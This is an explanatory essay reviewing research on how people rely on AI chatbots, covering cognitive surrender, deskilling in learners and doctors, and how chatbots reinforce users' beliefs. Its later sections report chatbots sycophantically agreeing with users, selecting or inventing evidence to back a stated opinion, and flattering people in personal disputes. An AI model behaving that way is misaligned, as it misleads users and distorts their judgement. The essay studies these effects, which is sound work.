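Shaw and Nave estimated how common surrender is by pooling the trials in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted 73.2% of these trials as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person rejected it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. With payment and feedback, the share counted as surrender fell to 57.9%.

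The 73.2% covers only trials in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, so it doesn't measure how often people surrender to AI overall. Accepting a right answer without thinking is just as much a surrender, but these experiments can't distinguish it from accepting the answer after checking it.

The categories also classify people's thinking by its result. Someone who works through the chatbot's explanation and is fooled counts as having surrendered, while someone who ignores its answer and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, even though she didn't use its help. To measure scrutiny directly, researchers could record whether people try the problem before asking, how long they spend on the reply and whether they can explain the answer afterwards.

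### Is a third system needed?

Shaw and Nave present these results as support for Tri-System Theory, which extends the two-system account of thinking popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning that an AI carries out outside the brain. They describe it as automated, based on data and responsive to what the person does.

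The theory describes several routes to an answer. In offloading, a person starts to think, gets help from System 3 and works that help into her own reasoning. In surrender, she has a brief intuitive reaction, then adopts the AI's answer without engaging System 2. In autopilot, she gives the AI's output as her response without thinking about the question at all. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes work by Chiriatti and colleagues, who instead call AI System 0 because it filters and arranges information before people start thinking about it.

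Three quantities are enough to reproduce the accuracy results: how often people asked the chatbot, how often they took its answer, and how well they did alone. In the first experiment, people asked on 54.4% of the questions where the chatbot was right and, when they asked, took its answer 92.7% of the time, which gives 50.4% correct. If they correctly answered 45.8% of the questions they didn't ask about, that adds 20.9 percentage points, for a total of 71.3%, compared with an observed 71.0%. The same calculation for questions where the chatbot was wrong gives at most 32.3%, compared with an observed 31.5%.

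That arithmetic would be the same if the advice came from a classmate or an answer sheet with mistakes in it. This doesn't refute Tri-System Theory, but it means the rise and fall in accuracy isn't evidence for the theory over ordinary advice-taking. The most useful comparison would be a group that received the same answers and explanations from a person, but none of the three experiments included one.

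Shaw and Nave's participants adopted about 80% of the AI's wrong answers, while people usually move only a third of the way towards a human adviser's answer. This difference is a better argument for something new, though the two numbers measure different things. Studies of the weight of advice ask people to commit to an estimate first, while Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to ask and may often have asked because they had no answer. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* did answer first, and they changed only about a third of their answers when an AI disagreed.

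Shaw and Nave say their third experiment helps distinguish surrender from a simple habit of deferring to a source that seems accurate, because feedback on errors should weaken that habit. Feedback and payment together did weaken it, more than doubling rejections of wrong answers. People still followed most of the wrong answers, but seven questions gave them little chance to learn how unreliable the chatbot was.

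Psychologists already call much of this behaviour automation bias. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes it as giving automated recommendations too much weight, checking them less and inheriting their errors. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader tendency to hand over judgement. That distinction may prove useful, but their experiments measured specific errors. For now, surrender is a reasonable name for a common way of using chatbots, and System 3 is mainly a proposal about what counts as part of the mind.

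### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, with 3,132 people, come closest to an independent replication. They used a different task and allowed participants to decline to answer. All participants got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

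In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined only 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI replies, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so using it must have led to wrong answers on some questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

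Some groups earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. This made people consult the AI slightly less and get more answers right, but they still seldom declined to answer. In the fourth experiment, people with AI declined 8% of the questions when money was at stake and 2% when it wasn't, compared with 41% and 32% for people without AI.

Whether following the AI was sensible depends on what people could know at the time, and nobody told the participants that it was nearly always wrong. Its unreliability therefore doesn't quite support Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that following it can't have been sensible delegation. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. A person who believed that chatbots get most film questions right should therefore have answered. That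 belief wasn't silly, because when the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

These experiments show that an available answer can remove people's doubt even when it adds no knowledge. Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* that it looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". These experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. IBM notes that the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Shaw and Nave's paper is also a preprint.

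### Accepting suggestions at work

Unlike these participants, workers usually know something about the task and may have used the same AI for months. Either could make them better at spotting errors, but experience with an AI that is nearly always right could also teach them to stop checking.

The same two-sided pattern appears in professional tasks. Business Report's *Why ‘cognitive surrender’ may be AI’s biggest workplace risk*, which summarises a Washington Post article, describes consultants who worked faster and better with AI on tasks within its abilities. On tasks beyond those abilities, people who relied on AI were more likely to make mistakes, often because they trusted its answers without looking closely. Automation bias is also an established concern in skilled work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on it among physicians, in mammography and in national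 security.

A count of the AI suggestions people accept at work would be hard to interpret on its own. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats accepting suggested code as delegation, just like leaving an AI's answer unrevised. But a programmer may accept a suggestion because it is quicker to fix than to type, then rewrite half of it. The log would not distinguish this from accepting the code and never looking at it again. To detect over-reliance, an employer would need to know which suggestions were wrong and how many of those remained in the finished work.

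### Making people think first

Warnings about bias did not protect people from slanted autocomplete suggestions, so some researchers instead try to make users think before they accept an AI's output. They add a step to the interface, called a cognitive forcing function. For example, it may ask users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests this idea in AI-assisted writing. The AI proposes a plan, and people rate whether it is ready to use. Some then get a prompt about the plan's assumptions, some get a what-if prompt, and some get neither. The researchers record how many people revise their ratings, along with over-reliance and the accuracy of people's feedback. The last two measures are needed because a prompt that made people distrust good plans would also change their ratings.

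An interface that reduces over-reliance on AI doesn't always improve decisions, because it can also lead people to reject right answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt makes people reject 40% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and that their own answers are right half of the time when they reject the AI's. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the prompt raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same prompt lowers accuracy from 90% to 87.5%. The more accurate the AI is, the better people have to be at spotting its errors for such a prompt to improve their decisions.

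Requiring people to ask for advice seems to offer little protection. In their fifth experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 7% right, compared with 2% and 11% in the previous experiment, where they had to ask. These were separate experiments, so the small differences may not be due to the display. In both, people saw the AI's answer without having to commit to their own first.

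Another approach is to have the AI decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. This avoids slowing people down when its answer is good, but the AI has to be able to predict when it is likely to be wrong. The approach could also backfire if people assumed that every answer the AI did give was correct.

### When deferring is rational

People learn most of what they know from others, and a patient can reasonably trust a pharmacist. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice when the AI is more accurate. The formula supports this, since someone who is right half the time gains most by always following a source that is right 90% of the time. Thinking harder is worthwhile only if it catches errors, and it takes time people could spend on something else.

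To defer rationally, though, a person needs some idea of how accurate the AI is on the question at hand, and its average accuracy can mislead her. A model might answer most questions about films correctly and still be wrong about almost every small visual detail, as the film experiments showed for one model. Wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones, so it is hard to spot errors from the wording. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

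People deciding whether to rely on an AI also need to know how accurate they are themselves. A plumber should give a chatbot less weight on a leaking valve than on a tax form, even if the chatbot is equally good at both. *AI as Part of Self* cites a framework that separates two ways people fall short of the best possible reliance. They can delegate too often or too rarely overall, or they can delegate the right amount but on the wrong questions. Only correcting the second error requires a better sense of when the AI is more accurate than they are, and telling everyone to trust AI less won't provide that.

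The value of checking an AI's answer also depends on the stakes. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch half of such errors, and an error would cost $100. The check is then worth $2.50 on average, which may not justify twenty minutes of work. If the error would cost $10,000, the same check is worth $250. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a heart medicine therefore has more reason to check the answer than someone who asks for a film recommendation, even if both trust the chatbot equally.

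People can learn from experience when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. Participants in the film experiments never found out, so they had no basis for adjusting their trust. A user could get this feedback by occasionally answering a question herself before asking the AI, then checking both answers against another source. She would have to keep doing this because models change and her own accuracy may decline without practice.

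## What people can do once the AI is taken away

A person can follow a chatbot's answers for months without anyone learning what she can do alone. Taking the chatbot away shows this, but the drop in her performance doesn't measure dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students solve 90% of problems with a chatbot and 60% after their teacher takes it away. If similar students who never had a chatbot also solve 60%, the chatbot helped while it was available and did no lasting harm. If they solve 75%, using the chatbot lowered the first group's unaided score by 15 percentage points.

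To test for dependence, researchers should randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how well the two groups do unaided. Gerlich's study of 666 people, summarised in *PAUSE* (2026), found that those who used AI more tended to do worse on critical thinking. But people who dislike working things out may also turn to AI more often, so the correlation can't show which came first.

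People who do poorly without AI may never have learned the skill, may have lost it, or may still have it but have stopped trying. Researchers can test for a failure to learn in trials with beginners. Testing for a loss requires people who were already good at the task, and testing for giving up requires counting the problems people don't attempt.

### Skills people never learn

The best-known trial with beginners took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students practised maths, some without AI and others with one of two chatbots. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without directly revealing the answer. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted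 generative AI harms high school math learning*.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without it (for example, about 50 points instead of 60). The GPT Tutor group only matched those students, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

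A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected the GPT Tutor group to do far better than everyone else. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

The trial covered four sessions at one school, and both chatbots used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes during practice, but students could copy its answers just as easily.

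Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar problem among professional programmers. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran the trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a set of Python tools for running several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and only some of them had an AI assistant, which could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

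The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer from the hand-coding group would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant.

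The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't show what the engineers would have known a month later. They also knew a quiz was coming but had instructions to work as fast as possible. Those instructions, which many workplaces also give, may have encouraged them to hand the coding over to the AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to move things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Students answered word problems no faster than before in supervised placement tests, where they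 couldn't easily use a chatbot.

In supervised tests, students' odds of answering word problems correctly also fell, by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 70% chance of being right to about 64%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The researchers argue that only AI use is likely to explain both changes. The rise on unsupervised tests does look like the result of students consulting chatbots during the test. But the fall on supervised tests could have a separate cause. If students had become worse readers, for example, their results would fall more on word problems than on graph problems, and chatbot use would hide the decline on unsupervised tests. The records don't show who used AI, and the figures on study time and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work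 for the company that owns ALEKS.

### Skills people lose

The main evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI is an image-recognition program that marks possible growths on the screen, so the evidence applies to language models only by analogy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

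That study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced the AI into routine work, and included only colonoscopies they did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

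No group of doctors worked without the AI throughout, so the study lacks the comparison needed to test for dependence. The patients examined without AI may have been different after the AI was introduced, or detection may vary with the season. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones.

A larger Norwegian study did not find a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

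| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was taken away differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' rate was somewhat better afterward, but almost all of that difference disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure. Three of these seven doctors had rates below the group's average before the AI and did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the group's rate in that phase mostly reflects the other four.

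Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary, like a driver's clumsiness in a manual car during a month of mostly driving an automatic. Alternatively, losing the AI may have made little difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors, because it hadn't improved their detection and they may have mostly ignored it. The two studies may not disagree, since a modest loss would fit both. After adjustment, the Polish study is compatible with a fall of 11 to 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors, which isn't adjusted for differences between patients, is compatible with a change ranging from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a larger growth.

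The Norwegian study had no group without AI either, and its doctors gained up to two years of experience while it ran. That experience could have hidden some loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that experts' unaided skill can decline while they use AI, but there is no good evidence that the loss is permanent.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop trying once AI help is removed. In their first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had access to GPT-5 for the first 12 and could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who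 had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap came from a design mistake, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by using the AI. The AI group therefore kept weaker participants than the other group did.

In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers used a short test to select participants before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions. Without AI, those who had used it answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

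The AI group did worse unaided in all three experiments, but clearly skipped more problems in only two, which didn't include the largest. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation separate from ability, because wrong answers weren't penalized, but people also skip problems they can't do. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, so those without AI had more practice and probably more correction before the final three problems. Some people in the AI group may have skipped problems because they found them harder.

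The researchers suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to find ordinary effort slow, and that people who haven't worked alone don't find out what they can do. Either could make someone give up early. The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people immediately after the AI was taken away, so they don't show whether the effect fades by the next morning or grows with daily use. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so skipping a question was easier than it would be in an exam.

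### Brain recordings in the MIT essay study

People who claim that chatbots damage thinking often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers split 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

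Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting them. Some of these effects persisted when the users wrote without ChatGPT. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

The connectivity figures come from electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes produced by large groups of brain cells. Connectivity here means a statistical relationship between the signals at two electrodes. It can show that brain activity differs between two tasks, as expected when one person is composing sentences and another is reading a chatbot's. But it doesn't measure how well someone reasons, whether they are learning, or whether they have lost a skill.

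Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, doubt even the claim that the ChatGPT group had weaker brain activity. The original study counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so fewer of these connections doesn't mean a group's brain activity was weak overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more such connections than the unaided group. Lower connectivity could also reflect shifting attention, a different strategy or less motivation.

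The statistics are hard to check as well. The researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance and didn't make clear how they corrected for that number. If none of the differences were real, 1,000 uncorrected tests would give about 50 false positives at the usual 5% threshold. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

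The finding that ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their essays is more believable, but people naturally find it harder to recite sentences they didn't write. People who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as unaided writers did, which suggests that recall depends on who writes the sentences.

The fourth session can't show dependence because it has no comparison group of people who wrote alone and hadn't used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions. Everyone who had previously written unaided was now using it. The study is best read as evidence that people remember less of an essay when a chatbot helps write it, and it doesn't show lasting harm to their ability to think.

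### Trials in which AI helped people learn

AI can also leave learners better off. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI answered 30.6% of questions correctly before the session and 56.3% afterwards. Having AI while learning added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still slightly ahead. Students with AI rated their knowledge no higher than the others did, so they didn't show the overconfidence of the Turkish students.

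Some trials compare AI with human tutors, which is a demanding standard. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. Its students without tutoring watched videos unrelated to the exam, and almost any practice should help more than that.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, tested a model that Google had adapted for teaching with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students who had help from the model went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The companies were testing their own product, and the study had no untutored group, so it couldn't show how much either kind of tutoring added. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*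 (2026) cites a randomised trial in university physics in which a purpose-built AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

Even early models could help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT hints led to significantly more learning than no hints, though the two kinds of hints didn't differ significantly. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned programming with or without an AI that wrote code for them. Once the AI was taken away, those who had used it did as well as the others, and a week later they did slightly but not significantly better.

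### Who does the exercise

The beginners with the code generator could get complete solutions and still learned, so an AI that gives answers doesn't always harm learning. They also modified code by hand as part of their training. The good and bad results differ most clearly in whether the learner still does the step that the exercise is meant to teach.

The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence for this because the researchers, not the students, decided who got answers and who got hints. Hints largely removed the harm, but students who got them did no better on the test than students who practised alone, so withholding answers doesn't guarantee that a student learns more.

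How people use the same AI also seems to matter. Anthropic watched screen recordings from its coding trial and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How the engineers used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
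| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed the coding over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The people who had the AI fix their errors took the longest and learned the least. Time spent on a task is therefore a poor guide to how much someone learns, and so is the number of questions they ask.

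These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the AI, so better programmers may have asked better questions. People in the second fraction experiment also chose how to use it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it. Both groups had practised without AI, so the 12-point difference is probably due to who chose not to use it. Self-selection could therefore account for the whole 11-point gap between hints and answers.

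*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reduces this problem by varying what participants had to pay for AI help with logic puzzles. People asked for help more when it was cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their earlier scores with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. That last result is still a correlation, but the experiment suggests that making it slightly inconvenient to ask for an answer could be a practical remedy.

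### Calculators and satellite navigation

People have handed arithmetic to calculators and route-finding to satellite navigation, and many don't miss either skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* argues that chatbots are different. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and judge whether the result makes sense, while a student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot may do neither. The paper also claims that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines didn't cause a similar decline in what students retained, but presents no data on them.

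The difference between the tools depends partly on what the user is trying to learn. For a nine-year-old learning long division, a calculator does the whole exercise. For an experienced programmer, a chatbot that writes routine code may be much like a calculator for someone who can already divide. Satellite navigation falls in between, since the driver chooses the destination and drives, but the device plans the route. Someone who follows it around a city for a year may never learn the streets, though this matters very little while her phone works.

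How much a lost skill matters depends first on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose AI raised a clinic's detection rate for growths by 3 percentage points when it was on, but lowered the doctors' rate by 6 points when it was off. The clinic would find more growths overall only if the AI was on for more than two thirds of procedures. If a tool is almost always available, even a large loss of unaided skill can be worth accepting, unless the rare failures are disastrous.

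People also need some skills to check the tool. A working calculator makes almost no arithmetic errors, so its user mainly has to catch her own typing mistakes. A chatbot can make errors that only someone who knows the subject would spot. The coding trial is worrying because the engineers who had used AI were furthest behind at finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise it. This argument weakens as models become more reliable, but someone still has to be able to check that they have improved.

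Other skills matter because people need them to learn something else. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which any calculator can handle but students need to understand before they can learn algebra. A retired accountant who lets a chatbot do her fractions loses almost nothing, but a twelve-year-old who does the same may be unable to follow an algebra lesson two years later.

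## How one conversation can reinforce a user's beliefs

A person's confidence in a belief can change within one conversation with a chatbot, whereas skills are gained or lost over weeks or months of use. Suppose a man suspects that his manager wants to push him out of his job. He tells a chatbot that she left him off a meeting invitation and asks what she is up to. The model has only his side, and preference training tends to reward agreement, so the reply may well treat the suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, so his next message mentions her "campaign" against him. That word is now part of the conversation, and the next reply builds on it.

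*Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, calls this process bidirectional belief amplification. A friend could also reinforce the user's beliefs this way, but a friend might know the manager or get tired of the subject.

The belief can also outlast the conversation if the chatbot saves notes about the user. It might write down that his manager is trying to force him out but omit how unsure he was at first. When he asks a week later for help with a routine email to her, the chatbot may write a guarded one, and he may take her puzzled reply as more evidence.

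### Counting one opinion three times

Suppose the man is 60% sure at the start and thinks of the chatbot as an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the confidence he should have after the adviser agrees with him:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if he is right / chance of agreement if he is wrong)

A user who is 60% sure of a suspicion puts the odds that it is true at 1.5 to 1. An adviser who is right 70% of the time would agree with a true suspicion 70% of the time and with a false one 30% of the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3, or about 2.3. The first agreement raises the user's confidence to about 78%, the second to 89% and the third to 95%.

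He did the arithmetic correctly but made a wrong assumption about the chatbot. If the chatbot would agree with anything, it is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. The fraction is then 1, and he should still be 60% sure no matter how many times it agrees.

Real models sometimes disagree. Suppose this one agrees automatically half of the time and is otherwise as good an adviser as he thinks. It would then agree 85% of the time if he is right and 65% of the time if he is wrong. Three agreements should raise his confidence to 77%, slightly less than it was after the first one. Even that is too high if all three replies rest on the same story, because an honest adviser who hears one side of a dispute and repeats the same verdict has given only one opinion. To learn more, the man would need someone with information of their own, such as a colleague who was at the meeting.

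### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used computer simulations, with no human participants, to examine whether a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly could still become convinced of something false. The simulated user starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each round she states an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, such as headlines from that day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. The chatbot reports one of them, and she updates her belief.

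An impartial chatbot picks the headline at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever headline best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent one. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

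Each headline changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% confident in the falsehood once she has seen twelve more headlines for it than against it. The settings imply that this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in about half of conversations with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, because the user becomes convinced of whichever opinion she voiced first. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 test that found sycophancy in roughly 50 to 70% of leading models' replies.

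The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot, so false information alone doesn't explain the effect.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. When it can choose between two true headlines, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the false view, compared with 40% for a headline picked at random. If a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot talks to an undecided user, 60% of the headlines she sees still support the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the headlines she sees support it, and her belief tends to grow. A few true but misleading headlines early on can therefore trap her in the false belief.

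Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10 to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals became less common because the flattery was easy to notice. A chatbot that selected true headlines misled this user more often than one that made headlines up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

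The danger to the warned user is small. Unlike the first user, who wrongly believed that the chatbot was impartial, she has a correct picture of it, and someone who reasons correctly from a correct picture can't often be 99% sure and wrong. In this model, her rate of spirals, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, can't exceed about 1%. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

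Real users may do better or worse than the simulated ones. The simulated user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a doctor. But real people may not discount flattery even when they notice it. Chandra and colleagues describe two well-publicised cases in which Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

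### Advice about quarrels

The simulation shows that sycophancy could mislead people, but only an experiment can show that it does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

The researchers first measured how sycophantic models were. They collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the eleven models tested sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so it doesn't show how often people side with someone who is in the wrong. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models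 did so far more often. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which are now out of date.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. Those who talked to the approving version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship.

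The effects were larger in two experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The approving reply raised their ratings of being in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points. Perhaps people are easier to sway about an imagined dispute because they know only what they have just read about it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after approving advice.

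None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare approval with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. People who talked to nobody might have ended up in between. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered. The "dependence" in the title refers to participants saying they were more likely to return to the approving chatbot.

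In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the approving reply influenced both groups about equally. Warnings about slanted autocomplete failed in a similar way. In both cases, the reason may be what the text left out. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view.

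### Delusions in case reports

In a few reported cases, people have come away from long conversations with chatbots believing very strange things. Psychiatrists have long used the term *folie à deux* for a delusion shared by two closely connected people, typically with one dominating the other and both cut off from anyone who might correct them. *Speaking to no one* applies the idea to chatbots without claiming that a chatbot believes anything. On this view, a chatbot can help sustain a delusion because it responds as a partner would and the exchange suppresses contradiction.

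Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that three features of chatbots may combine to reinforce a user's beliefs. Chatbots mirror the user's language, generate content around the user's own life, and validate ideas without testing them against reality. Augustin and colleagues offer this as a framework for research and haven't yet shown that these features cause delusions.

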